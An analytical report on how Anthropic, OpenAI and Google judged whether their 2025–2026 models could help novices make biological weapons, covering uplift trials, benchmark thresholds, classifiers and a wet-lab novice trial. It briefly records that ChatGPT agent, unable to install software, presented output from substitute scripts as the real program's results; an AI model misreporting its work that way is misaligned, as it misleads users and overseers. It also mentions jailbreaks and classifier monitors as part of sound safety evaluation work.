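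The difference between a test score and a company's decision is even clearer for o3. According to OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the company's safety advisers reviewed the model in April 2025, the same month SecureBio published its scores for it, and decided that it did not reach High in biology. By then, FRI's median forecast for the VCT had already proved wrong, while an AI Digest respondent who had answered No was still right.

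Testing whether people underestimate uplift requires asking them to predict the result of an uplift trial before they see it. In August 2025, the research group Active Site asked FRI to collect such forecasts for a randomized trial with novices in a laboratory, according to FRI's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

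## Why did Anthropic apply stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4?

In February 2025, Anthropic reported in its *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, an account of the new model's safety tests, that the model was "sufficiently far away" from the ASL-3 thresholds to release with ordinary safeguards. But it also saw "a substantial probability that our next model may require ASL-3 safeguards." Most of the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute finished collecting that month were for much later, in the 2030s.

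Like Amodei's "substantial risk" in 2023, "substantial probability" could mean almost any number, but the forecast clearly applied to the next model. Anthropic released that model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025 under the ASL-3 Standard because it could no longer show that the model was below the CBRN-3 threshold, although it had not found that the model crossed it.

### The planning trials behind the warning

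The February warning was based partly on two uplift trials in which participants had 12 hours, spread over two days, to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control groups had only basic internet resources, while the other groups also had a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet without safeguards. Specialists at the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

In the trial with outside participants, recruited through the company Sepal, the average score was 24 percent without the model and 50 percent with it. Anthropic employees averaged 27 percent without it and 57 percent with it. Anthropic put the uplift at about 2.1 times. RAND and OpenAI had found no uplift near that size with the models of 2023, but the tasks and scoring rules were different, so the three sets of results don't form a trend.

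Anthropic had registered in advance that an average score of 80 percent in the group with the model would indicate ASL-3 capabilities. An average below 50 percent would suggest that participants had got several key steps wrong. From further analysis of the threat, Anthropic concluded that an uplift of 5 times or more would add significant risk, and that 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable. Those uplift figures were meant for a real-world trial, in which people would also need materials, practical skill and persistence. Anthropic applied similar figures to written plans to be conservative.

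Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed under the 2.8 mark, and no participant produced a convincing plan without critical failures. One Anthropic employee scored 91 percent, but even the highest-scoring plan written with the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail in practice. A plan can score high and still fail when the rubric gives credit for each step. For example, a plan with ten of eleven equally weighted steps right scores 91 percent, even if the mistake in the remaining step would make the whole plan fail.

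The trials therefore showed a large gain in scores but no workable plans. The trend still worried Anthropic, because the model gave better advice on key steps than its predecessors, made fewer mistakes on the critical ones, and could help with a long task without losing track of it. Anthropic responded by speeding up work on classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor a model's conversations and block dangerous ones.

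### What Opus 4 scored

Three months later, Anthropic reported a new round of tests in its *System Card* (2025), which covers Claude Opus 4 and a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The main results for the novice threshold were as follows.

| Test | Marks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less: acceptable risk; 5 times or more: significant added risk | about 2.1 times, later regraded to 1.53 | 2.53 times |
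| Long-form virology tasks | below 50%: rule-out; above 80%: rule-in | 69.7% (one task) | 83% and 72% (two tasks) |
| VCT | experts' average, 22.1% | above the mark | above the mark, slightly higher |
| Weapons knowledge questions | at least as good as experts on 27 of 33 | 18 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench, four sections | human level on all four | too easy to rule anything out | human level or better on three |
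| Expert red-teaming | no fixed mark | ASL-3 protections not warranted | "substantially increased risk" in some areas; critical errors remained |

For the planning trial, Anthropic hired outside participants and put 8 to 10 in each group. The control group averaged 25 percent, the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42 percent, and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63 percent. Every participant still made critical errors.

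Deloitte had changed its rubric since February. Under the new one, the uplift from Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from about 2.1 times to 1.53. The uplift from Opus 4 was 2.53 times, which is 65 percent higher than Sonnet's new figure and 20 percent higher than its old one. The 65 percent figure is the better comparison because it uses the same rubric for both models.

The regrading also shows how much the result depends on the rubric, so a mark of 2.8 means little unless the rubric stays fixed. Changing the rubric cut the measured uplift of the same model by more than a quarter, but the mark did not change. If the old rubric would have raised the Opus 4 result in the same proportion, the uplift would have been about 3.5 times (2.53 × 2.1/1.53), well above the mark. This is only a rough illustration, because the two rubrics may not differ by a constant factor.

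The long-form virology tasks gave the most alarming result. In these tasks, the model works alone, using tools to solve a long series of connected problems in designing a workflow and writing laboratory protocols. SecureBio, Deloitte and another contractor, Signature Science, helped develop them. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task, above the rule-in mark, and 72 percent on the other, in the uncertain range between the marks. It improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet mostly in designing genetic sequences, and less in writing protocols.

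Both scores count the best of five attempts, which makes them hard to compare with what a novice would get. A model that succeeds on 22 percent of attempts has about a 71 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts (1 − 0.78⁵).

Anthropic raised the same problem with another test in the same round, a set of questions about engineering harmless organisms. Opus 4 averaged 45 percent, but scored 81 percent if graders took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would be unable to check the answers. Counting the best attempt lowers the chance of missing an ability, so it is useful for ruling a threshold out, but it is weak evidence that a model has crossed one. Anthropic did not treat the 83 percent as proof that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and wrote only that the scores raised its level of concern.

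The other written tests added little. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already beaten the expert virologists on the VCT, so that test could no longer rule out ASL-3 for either model. Anthropic had declared LAB-Bench useless for the same purpose in February but ran it again in May. Opus 4 matched or beat people on three sections and did much worse than them at reading scientific figures.

Opus 4 did no better than earlier models on the knowledge questions. Deloitte's staff wrote 33 of them, and graders compared the models' answers with those that experts had given in the summer of 2024. Opus 4 beat the experts on 17, well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its predecessor had each beaten them on 18, according to the May report, though the February report listed 17 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A difference of one question means nothing, and Anthropic considered the test unreliable because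 people graded it by hand. Still, scores had not improved over three models, while results in the planning trial had improved a great deal, so greater factual knowledge is unlikely to explain why people with Opus 4 wrote better plans. The model may have been better at using tools and keeping track of a long project.

The last piece of evidence came from people who questioned the models directly. Deloitte's biosecurity staff spent three days probing versions with and without safeguards. They thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in certain parts of the process, but did not say the same of Sonnet 4. Both models still made errors that would have stopped many attackers. Several of Anthropic's outside testers also reported that Opus 4 behaved "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. This is a strong statement from experienced people, but nobody can check it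 or measure the next model against it.

### Why a result under the mark did not settle the matter

Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 times was below Anthropic's limit of 2.8, so by the company's own figures the risk was acceptable. Anthropic nevertheless applied stronger safeguards, calling the result "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3."

The size of the trial offers a good defense of this. With 8 to 10 people in each group, chance could easily have moved the average by several points. Anthropic reported the averages as 25 ± 13 and 63 ± 13 percent. If the second numbers are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the calculation goes like this:

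1. The typical chance error in each average is 13/√9, or about 4.3 points. That is 17 percent of the control group's average and 7 percent of the Opus 4 group's.
2. The error in the ratio of the two averages is about √(0.17² + 0.07²), or 19 percent.
3. A 95 percent confidence interval for the true uplift then runs from about 1.7 to 3.8 times.

The true uplift could therefore have been well over 2.8 times. The same calculation for Sonnet 4, whose group scored 42 ± 11 percent, gives a range of about 1.1 to 2.6 times, which is entirely below 2.8. On this reading of Anthropic's ± figures, the trial supports treating the two models differently. If the figures are already 95 percent margins of error, both ranges are wider and include 2.8, so the trial distinguishes the models less clearly.

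To rule out a danger, a company should compare the top of the range, not the average, with the threshold. Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4 was reasonable by that standard, but its published rule is to compare only the average.

The upper mark, an uplift of 5 times, had a worse flaw because the trial could not reach it. The control group scored 25 percent, so even if everyone with Opus 4 had written a perfect plan, the uplift would have been only 4 times. In May Anthropic also gave an alternative mark, a "raw uplift" of 0.8 or more. If that means a difference of 80 percentage points between the groups, it was also impossible, because the largest possible difference was 75. On that reading, the trial could show that Opus 4 was below the threshold or leave the question open, but it could not show by either measure that the model had reached the threshold.

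Anthropic registered a threshold for the February trials that would at least have been attainable, an average score of 80 percent. With a control group at 25 percent, that equals an uplift of 3.2 times. Opus 4's 63 percent is below the threshold but in the uncertain range above 50 percent.

None of the results was decisive. One virology task exceeded a rule-in mark under generous scoring, the planning trial came in just under a rule-out mark with a wide margin of error, and the knowledge test showed no change. The experts saw more risk but also fatal mistakes. This evidence didn't prove that Opus 4 could guide a novice to a weapon. But the policy in force since October 2024 required Anthropic's staff to prove that the model was far from being able to, and they couldn't.

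### A decision that came before the results

According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided after the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to put the stronger safeguards on its next, most advanced model, even if it had not yet determined that they were necessary. The decision did not depend on any of these scores. Anthropic wanted the protections to work before it had to rely on them, and it wanted to start finding the faults it expected in the first version.

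The February warning and the May activation are therefore not independent. Anthropic predicted that its next model might need ASL-3 safeguards, then decided to apply them to that model whether or not it did. The test results still mattered, because if Opus 4 had scored no better than its predecessor, Anthropic could have described the safeguards as a rehearsal. Instead it had to admit that it could not rule out the need for them. But the date of the announcement reflects the release schedule and the readiness of the safeguards at least as much as a change in what models could do.

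Anthropic also gave a practical reason for acting early. It wrote that the closer a model is to a threshold, the longer it takes to determine whether the model has crossed it. A company that waits for an answer must keep testing while its competitors release their models. If its safeguards are ready, it can apply them, release the model sooner and finish the tests later. Anthropic pointed out that its policy allows it to deploy a model under a higher standard than it is sure the model needs.

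Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that when it was unclear whether a model could help a novice terrorist make a far more destructive weapon, "we want to bias towards caution." He said the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, but that someone could try to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu, and "our modeling suggests that this might be possible." The word "might" matters because every participant in the trial had failed to produce a sound plan.

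Caution is easier to justify when safeguards impose less of a burden, and Anthropic designed these to be narrow. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. They target long chains of related questions rather than single facts that anyone can look up, because the experts Anthropic consulted thought a model would mainly help through repeated conversations over a long project. Organizations with a legitimate need can apply for exemptions. Anthropic expected the classifiers to flag some harmless questions, and it described the additional computing power they require as moderate.

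The security half of the standard comprises more than 100 controls meant to stop criminals and other non-state groups from stealing the model's weights. For example, two people must authorize any access to the weights, and limits on outgoing network traffic make such a large file slow to copy. Perrigo reported that Anthropic still considered itself vulnerable to theft by governments. He also reported that an outsider had found one universal jailbreak, a prompting method that defeats all of a model's safeguards at once, through a bounty program. Anthropic fixed it and paid the finder $25,000.

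### Were the tests, or the rule, too loose?

Nobody in the trial did laboratory work, and nobody's plan would have succeeded, so a skeptic could say that Anthropic raised an alarm over weak evidence about weapons. Anthropic conceded much of this. It didn't know how uplift on a written test translates into real-world uplift, and relied on a probabilistic model for its best estimates. It was also unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with knowledge. The experts it surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, but some thought people overstated it as a barrier. Anthropic had paid for longer studies of this question.

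This is a good objection to citing the activation as proof that Opus 4 was dangerous, but a weaker one to the activation itself. If the tests can't distinguish a dangerous model from a harmless one, that is a reason to apply safeguards until better tests exist, provided the safeguards aren't too burdensome. This was roughly Ho and Berg's position.

The opposite complaint, that the rule leaves Anthropic too much discretion, is harder to answer. The best example is Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 55 percent on one virology task and 63.5 percent on the other. Both scores are above the 50 percent rule-out mark, and in that range Anthropic's own scheme calls for further evaluation. Sonnet 4 also did better than the human experts on the VCT. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 4 was below the *rule-in* mark and released it under the ASL-2 Standard. But Opus 4's score of 72 percent was also below the rule-in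 mark, and Anthropic counted it among its reasons for concern about that model.

Anthropic had other reasons to treat the smaller model as safer. Deloitte's red-teamers found it similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and its uplift in the planning trial was 1.70 times. However, the trial used an early version that was probably less capable than the released model. Anthropic planned more tests but didn't expect them to change its decision. The decision may well have been right, but the published marks don't determine it, because reasonable people could weigh the tests differently.

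Anthropic also changed other thresholds between the two reports. In February, it said a model would reach the VCT threshold by performing consistently at expert level in all the subfields of virology, which few individual experts can do. In May, the threshold was the experts' average score. The new threshold is easier for a model to reach, which made the test more cautious but also uninformative, because models had already passed that threshold before Anthropic adopted it. Anthropic understandably keeps some of its thresholds and results secret. It shares its full assessment with the outside organizations that test its models before release, but the public can't check how much the unpublished results affected the decision.

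Under the policy, one team runs the tests and writes a report, and a separate team critiques it. The company officer responsible for the policy and the chief executive then decide. All of these people work for Anthropic, and Perrigo noted that the only penalty for breaking the policy is damage to the company's reputation. Critics he described feared that companies would drop such policies when they mattered most. In May 2025 Anthropic instead chose the stricter option, but that doesn't show what it would have done if the safeguards had not been ready.

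Anthropic also had to show that Opus 4 did not need the even stronger ASL-4 Standard, and the evidence on this question was more consistent. A specialist who spent two days discussing the design of new threats with several versions of the model found it about as capable as Claude 3.7 Sonnet without refusals. Anthropic found that all the models scored clearly below the rule-out mark on four of six computational biology tests. Many answers scored above it on the other two, but the company found that models could sometimes get high scores by looking up or remembering published results instead of doing the analysis.

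### How a provisional finding became the default

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return it to the ASL-2 Standard if the model turned out to be below the threshold. It has since extended the safeguards to later models without settling the question. Anthropic's summaries of its models' safety tests (2026) list such protections for every release from Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 to Claude Haiku 5.5 in October 2026.

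In a trial with experts, people using Claude Opus 4.5 scored much higher and made fewer critical errors than those using earlier models, but their protocols still contained errors that made them unworkable. In a virology trial in February 2026, people using Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer critical errors than people working alone but still didn't fully succeed. These results make it more likely than it was in May 2025 that models have crossed the novice threshold, but they don't establish it.

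In April 2026 Anthropic began to assess models under its rewritten policy. In its summaries, it calls the new novice threshold CB-1 and the higher threshold CB-2. CB-2 covers weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 did. CB-1 excludes nuclear and radiological weapons and less destructive biological ones, so even a firm finding about it would not fully answer the question Anthropic left open about Opus 4.

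By September 2026, sixteen months after activating the safeguards, Anthropic had neither confirmed nor withdrawn its suspicion about Opus 4. It came closest to a firm finding in June 2026, when it wrote of Claude Sonnet 5 that "we think it is capable of" giving such help, and of the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 that its abilities in biology exceeded the company's safety thresholds. But in July, in its summary for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic wrote that it was "difficult to say with full confidence whether any model passes" the novice threshold, and "any model" includes Opus 4. It repeated this in September for Claude Fable 5.1.

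Anthropic's reasoning changed between 2025 and 2026. In 2025 it ran a trial with human participants and asked whether the results could rule out that the model had reached the threshold. In 2026 it usually compared a new model with older ones. Opus 5 was more capable than models Anthropic had "conservatively treated" as able to help novices, so Anthropic treated it the same way. Claude Opus 5.5 was about as capable as those models and got the same treatment. For Haiku 5.5, a small, fast model, Anthropic ran only automated tests before applying the CB-1 safeguards.

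Treating a model as possibly dangerous because it is better at biology than another possibly dangerous model is a sensible precaution, but it adds no evidence about the threshold. Each decision carries over the uncertainty of the one before, so a growing list of models "treated as" CB-1 may look like a series of new findings even though it repeats the same judgment.

Anthropic has been more definite about CB-2. When it released Opus 4.5, it warned that clearly ruling out the next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible," but it has continued to conclude that its models fall short. For Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, it relied heavily on experts who found that the model struggled to produce new ideas, sometimes misrepresented the scientific literature because it had relied on abstracts, and made errors that non-expert users didn't notice. The company still restricts that model's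 help with some biology research that has both legitimate and harmful uses.

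## How did OpenAI, Google and xAI reach their conclusions in 2025?

On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer, under stronger safeguards. Anthropic had done the same with Claude Opus 4 about two months earlier, and Google DeepMind followed on August 1 with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both called the step a precaution. By then, OpenAI had been publishing ratings of its models for a year and warnings for several months, so outsiders can compare what it expected with what it later did.

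### From Low to Medium in 2024

In August 2024, OpenAI rated GPT-4o Low for biological threats after testing how much the model helped experts and novices answer questions about creating one. Luca Righetti reviewed the published results in *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*. Novices seemed to score 20 to 30 percent with only the internet and 50 to 70 percent with GPT-4o, while experts with the internet scored 30 to 50 percent. At the midpoints, the novices' uplift was 2.4 times (60/25). Anthropic measured a similar uplift of 2.53 times for Opus 4, which made it unwilling to rule out danger, and it applied its strongest safeguards yet. The two models weren't necessarily equally useful, because answering questions is easier than writing a whole plan, which was the task in Anthropic's test. An uplift figure therefore means little until developers agree on the task.

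OpenAI raised its rating to Medium with o1-preview on September 12, 2024. In one test, 44 biology specialists compared models' answers to long written questions with experts' answers. OpenAI took the experts' answers from the three best that people with internet access had given in an earlier study, so the bar was fairly high. Without its safety training, o1-preview won 72 percent of the comparisons on accuracy, up from 52 percent for GPT-4o. Six biologists also used o1-preview for a week, and all found that it helped significantly beyond what the internet offered. The model mostly failed at tasks that required using websites or laboratory software.

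OpenAI concluded that o1-preview could help experts plan but could not enable novices to make a biological threat, because doing so "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace." The company added that the help for experts might be an early sign of what would come later.

### Could the tests rule out High?

Righetti, who worked for Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, argued in October 2024 that OpenAI's tests didn't support its claim about novices. OpenAI was still developing a hands-on laboratory test with Los Alamos, so it had relied on three multiple-choice tests. A test can rule out the danger only if it is clearly easier than helping a novice in the lab and the model clearly fails it, so he checked each test for both conditions.

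| Test | o1-preview | Experts | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in protocols) | 74.5%, final version 81% | about 79%, with internet access | The model did about as well as the experts |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 69.1% | not published at the time | Nobody could tell whether the model had failed |
| Cloning Scenarios (planning DNA work) | 39.4% | 60%, with specialist software | The model did worse, but the test may be harder than helping a novice |

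The model clearly trailed the experts only on Cloning Scenarios, which its designers built to test whether models can help professional biologists with original research. A model could fail it and still coach a beginner through simpler work. OpenAI also used only 33 questions, so each was worth about three percentage points. Four of the five model versions it tested got the same score, 13 right (39.4 percent), and Righetti wondered whether something had gone wrong with the measurement.

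He also thought OpenAI should have estimated how much better the model might do once people learned to use it well. Anthropic had done this for Claude 3. The model had triggered none of Anthropic's hard CBRN tests, but the company estimated a 30 percent chance that it would trigger at least one within three months. OpenAI published no such estimate for o1-preview.

BioLP-bench is another protocol test, and its developer raised a further problem in reply. GPT-4o and an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had similar scores on ProtocolQA, 53 and 48 percent, but on BioLP-bench GPT-4o scored 17 percent and Claude only 7. Two tests of supposedly the same skill therefore gave very different measures of the gap between the models.

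OpenAI did not respond in the discussion under Righetti's post, but its later system cards included some of what he had asked for. By July 2025 it had a human baseline for the tacit-knowledge test. The experts' consensus answers scored 80 percent, and an expert at the 80th percentile scored 63 percent. If the questions had not changed, o1-preview's score of 69.1 percent was already higher than most of the experts' scores when OpenAI cited the test in 2024. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because OpenAI scored the consensus of the model's 32 attempts at each question. OpenAI also turned ProtocolQA into a harder test with written answers and had 19 scientists with doctorates take it.

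Righetti was right about the tests. OpenAI's claim about novices may still have been correct, but it relied on the skeptics' general argument about tacit knowledge, which OpenAI had not tested.

### Three warnings in five months

In February 2025, OpenAI released deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports. OpenAI's *Deep research System Card* (2025), dated February 25, still listed CBRN risk as Medium, but the company now warned that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Fortune (2025) noted that the card came out weeks after the tool.

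The tool ran on an early version of o3. When OpenAI released the full o3 in April, it repeated the warning and rated the model below High. This was OpenAI's first release under the second version of its Preparedness Framework, which had no Medium level. Outsiders could therefore tell how close a model was to High only from OpenAI's wording.

The third and most explicit warning came on June 18, 2025, when OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected "upcoming AI models" to reach High in biology. The post listed no new scores. OpenAI said its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon, and that it was planning laboratory trials in which novices would attempt harmless tasks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Axios for *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that the company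 expected "some of the successors of our o3" to reach that level, but OpenAI gave no date.

ChatGPT agent came out 29 days later, about three months after the April warning and 142 days after the February one. OpenAI's forecasts of its own decision were correct, as they should have been so close to the launch. A company that launches a product in mid-July has probably seen at least some of its test results by mid-June, and it also decides what rating the product gets. The February warning is more impressive because it came before two more rounds of testing, but OpenAI was still forecasting its own decision.

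By June, OpenAI had also put early versions of the safeguards on o3, which didn't require them, and had used the experience to fix problems in its monitoring and human review.

### What ChatGPT agent could do that o3 could not

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk, but the test results in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) show little sign of a jump in capability.

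| Test | ChatGPT agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | no higher than earlier models | human average 40%, which even GPT-4o beat |
| Protocol troubleshooting, 108 written answers | highest of the models shown, but below 42% | median expert 42%, experts' consensus 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | between 63% and 80% | 80th-percentile expert 63%, experts' consensus 80% |
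| World-Class Biology, 10 selected questions | 4 right | o3 averaged 1.5 right |

GPT-4o, which OpenAI had rated Low, was already above the human average on the virology questions, so that test can't explain a move to High. On protocols, all the models still scored below the median expert. In April, OpenAI published a score of 43 percent for o3, just above that median, but lowered the score after removing more cases in which the model could have found the answers online.

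The best evidence of a change came from SecureBio, where eight staff members tried a helpful-only version of the agent. They found it about as good as o3 on most tasks but better on those that required finding and combining many sources. They also gave it ten World-Class Biology questions that required searching the literature, chosen because o3 usually got them wrong. An agent no better than o3 would have had about a 5 percent chance of getting at least four right, as this one did, assuming the questions were equally hard. The result suggests an improvement, but the test compared the agent with o3 only where o3 was weakest. In another test, the agent couldn't install a piece of design software, so it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as results from the real program.

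Seven outside specialists then spent three to five hours each with a helpful-only version and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They thought it could greatly help graduate students and researchers from neighboring fields, perhaps by cutting days of reading to minutes. An inexperienced user would still need laboratory skills and judgment. The model also made mistakes in details that could set back even a partly experienced person by months.

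OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It argued that its earlier models had already been "on the cusp" and that a series of small improvements could take a model past the threshold. This reasoning is sensible, because a company that compares each model only with the one before may never find a difference large enough to act on. But it doesn't explain why OpenAI acted in July, since o3 was also one small step beyond its predecessor and OpenAI had left it below High. The readiness of the safeguards probably influenced the timing, as it did at Anthropic.

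The post *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards* gives a similar reading of the scores and points to a more important change. OpenAI had previously argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous abilities, but its case now depended on safeguards. These include a filter that picks out conversations about biology and a second model that checks them for dangerous content. The second model caught 84 percent of the dangerous content in a set of deliberately difficult examples. UK AISI found seven attacks that worked across many requests, and OpenAI patched them before release. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological security, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

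In August, OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, as High in the same way and again wrote that it had no definitive evidence.

### A trial with novices, but with the safeguards on

OpenAI ran a trial with people before releasing ChatGPT agent. In the main round, a contractor recruited people with backgrounds in science or engineering but not biology. Each person took two one-hour quizzes on different topics, each with 10 to 15 long-answer questions. They used search engines but no language model for the first quiz, and ChatGPT agent for the second. Graders gave partial credit for specific and complete answers.

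| Quiz | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| First topic | 44.7% ± 4.3 (38 people) | 50.5% ± 7.9 (48 people) |
| Second topic | 37.8% ± 7.4 (48 people) | 36.9% ± 9.7 (33 people) |

The ± figures are 95 percent margins of error, so it's possible to work out how large an effect the trial leaves open:

1. On the first topic, the agent's users scored 5.8 points higher. The margin of error for the difference is √(4.3² + 7.9²), or about 9 points, so the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 15.
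2. On the second topic, they scored 0.9 points lower, with a margin of about 12 points. The range runs from a loss of 13 points to a gain of 11.
3. Even at the top of each range, the uplift would be only about 1.3 times.

OpenAI designed the trial to detect a large effect, which it defined as 0.6 standard deviations, or roughly 14 to 16 points on these quizzes. It reported that the agent had no effect of that size. The trial is fairly good evidence that the agent, as released, gave novices little help with an hour's written work.

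OpenAI's trial can't show whether the underlying model had reached High, because OpenAI was testing the safeguards and left them on. Anthropic's planning trial was smaller but is much more relevant to a capability threshold, because it used a model without safeguards.

### Google's early warning

Google DeepMind reached its decision almost entirely through expert judgment. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, the company runs early-warning tests with an "alert threshold." A model that crosses this threshold may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. An alert is therefore a short-range forecast, although Google doesn't attach a probability to it.

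Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered the alert for the first CBRN level, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025). To reach the level itself, a model must significantly assist someone with few resources, and so substantially increase their ability to cause mass casualties compared with using no generative AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro had triggered an alert earlier, but for cyberattacks.

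Google used three kinds of evidence:

- *Multiple-choice questions.* Deep Think outscored Google's previous best model on every public test shown. Google averaged the scores over 100 runs, shuffling the order of the answers each time.
- *Written answers.* Specialists compared the new model's answers with those of earlier models to the same questions. Deep Think often gave more detail and was sometimes more accurate, but it didn't consistently get through all the most difficult steps.
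- *Expert red-teaming.* Eight internal and seven external experts worked through scenarios and estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model but thought it gave substantial uplift at some stages, compared with web searches.

Google wrote that the experts' assessment and the model's general abilities were the main reasons for the alert. It did not publish the experts' estimates, so outsiders cannot tell whether "substantial" meant a doubling or a tenfold increase, or how much the fifteen experts disagreed. The experts also estimated the uplift without observing any novices. In interim results, outside testers found some errors that only an expert would notice, which is a serious weakness because Google's definition concerns inexperienced users.

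Google concluded that it needed more study to decide whether Deep Think had reached the critical level. Meanwhile, it released the model with measures to block dangerous answers, monitor use and disable abusive accounts. Google's internal safety council reviewed the case for these measures before launch. The company's protections against theft of the model already met the standard in its framework.

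Google had not issued a series of public warnings as OpenAI had. Fortune reported in April 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and had still not published one a week after saying the card was "forthcoming."

### How independent were the companies' findings?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all concluded within eleven weeks that they needed stronger biological safeguards. Their evidence overlapped a good deal, so their conclusions were not three separate confirmations.

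| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial with people | planning trial, safeguards removed | novice quizzes, safeguards on | none reported |
| SecureBio's virology questions | yes | yes | yes, an earlier version |
| LAB-Bench | yes | yes, protocol section rewritten | yes |
| Outside specialists | Deloitte, SecureBio, Signature Science | Gryphon, SecureBio, Signature Science | unnamed testers |

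If SecureBio's virology questions turn out to be a poor guide to practical skill, all three companies' assessments share that weakness. Relying on a few specialist firms is understandable, because few people know both the biology and how to test a language model, but it means that one firm's view of which steps matter can influence several companies' conclusions.

The three companies' results are stronger evidence together if their tests were independent, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a company's tests fail to rule out a threshold 90 percent of the time when the model is past it, and 30 percent of the time when it isn't. One such result favors the model being past the threshold by 3 to 1, and three independent results favor that possibility by 27 to 1. If all three companies used the same test, and it misled them all in the same way, the ratio would still be 3 to 1.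 The real case is somewhere in between, since the companies tested different models and added work of their own.

Google's red-teaming and Anthropic's planning trial were the most distinct pieces of evidence. Experts at all three companies similarly reported that the models helped substantially at some stages but made errors that could stop someone who didn't recognize them.

The companies may not have made their decisions independently. Anthropic's announcement in May made it easier for competitors to add restrictions, because they would no longer be the only ones with them. It also made it harder to explain why a similarly capable model didn't need them.

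xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025. In a table of human uplift trials from that month, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, credited one to Anthropic and none to xAI or five other developers. The table isn't complete, since it also has none for OpenAI, which published its novice quizzes that month and had run the GPT-4 trial earlier. But without a trial of its own, xAI's position on Grok 4 adds nothing to the evidence about what people can do with a model's help.

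### Neither company announced a crossing

In the summer of 2025, neither OpenAI nor Google said that a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI "treated" ChatGPT agent and gpt-5-thinking as High, and Google marked Deep Think's result as needing more evaluation. OpenAI came slightly closer to saying so, because it said it believed that small steps could add up and take a model across the threshold. Google said only that Deep Think might have reached the critical level.

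Google then changed the framework it would use to answer the question. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had sharpened its definitions of the critical levels to focus on the most serious threats. In April 2026, it added another kind of threshold, "tracked capability levels," in some areas. Rating a 2026 model under the new definitions wouldn't necessarily settle the question Google left open about Deep Think.

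## Could the models of 2025 help novices in a real laboratory?

In the summer of 2025, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were strengthening the safeguards on their models, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience attempted biology tasks at a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts. About half could use the three companies' newest models, and the rest had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that after eight weeks, 4 of the 77 people with models (5.2 percent) and 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent) had completed the three core tasks.

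The research group Active Site ran the trial to find out whether a novice could use a model to do laboratory work that would otherwise be beyond them. Models had scored highly on tests, but nobody knew whether they could help in this way, as one of the organizers wrote for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Luca Righetti, who had criticized OpenAI's biology tests in 2024, was one of the trial's two senior authors.

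### How the trial worked

The researchers excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological science. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how to do it, and had them choose materials from a list that included many they didn't need. Everyone worked alone and could attempt each task as often as they liked.

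The tasks resembled stages in making a virus from its genetic sequence, but they used harmless materials and did not form a single project. Participants first had to show they could measure small volumes accurately. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive in culture, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus. A fifth task was measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

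People in the model group could switch freely among the companies' models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and, from August, GPT-5. The companies' safety classifiers were turned off. The control group could use search engines, videos and online textbooks, but the researchers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search results. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the researchers randomly assigned them to groups.

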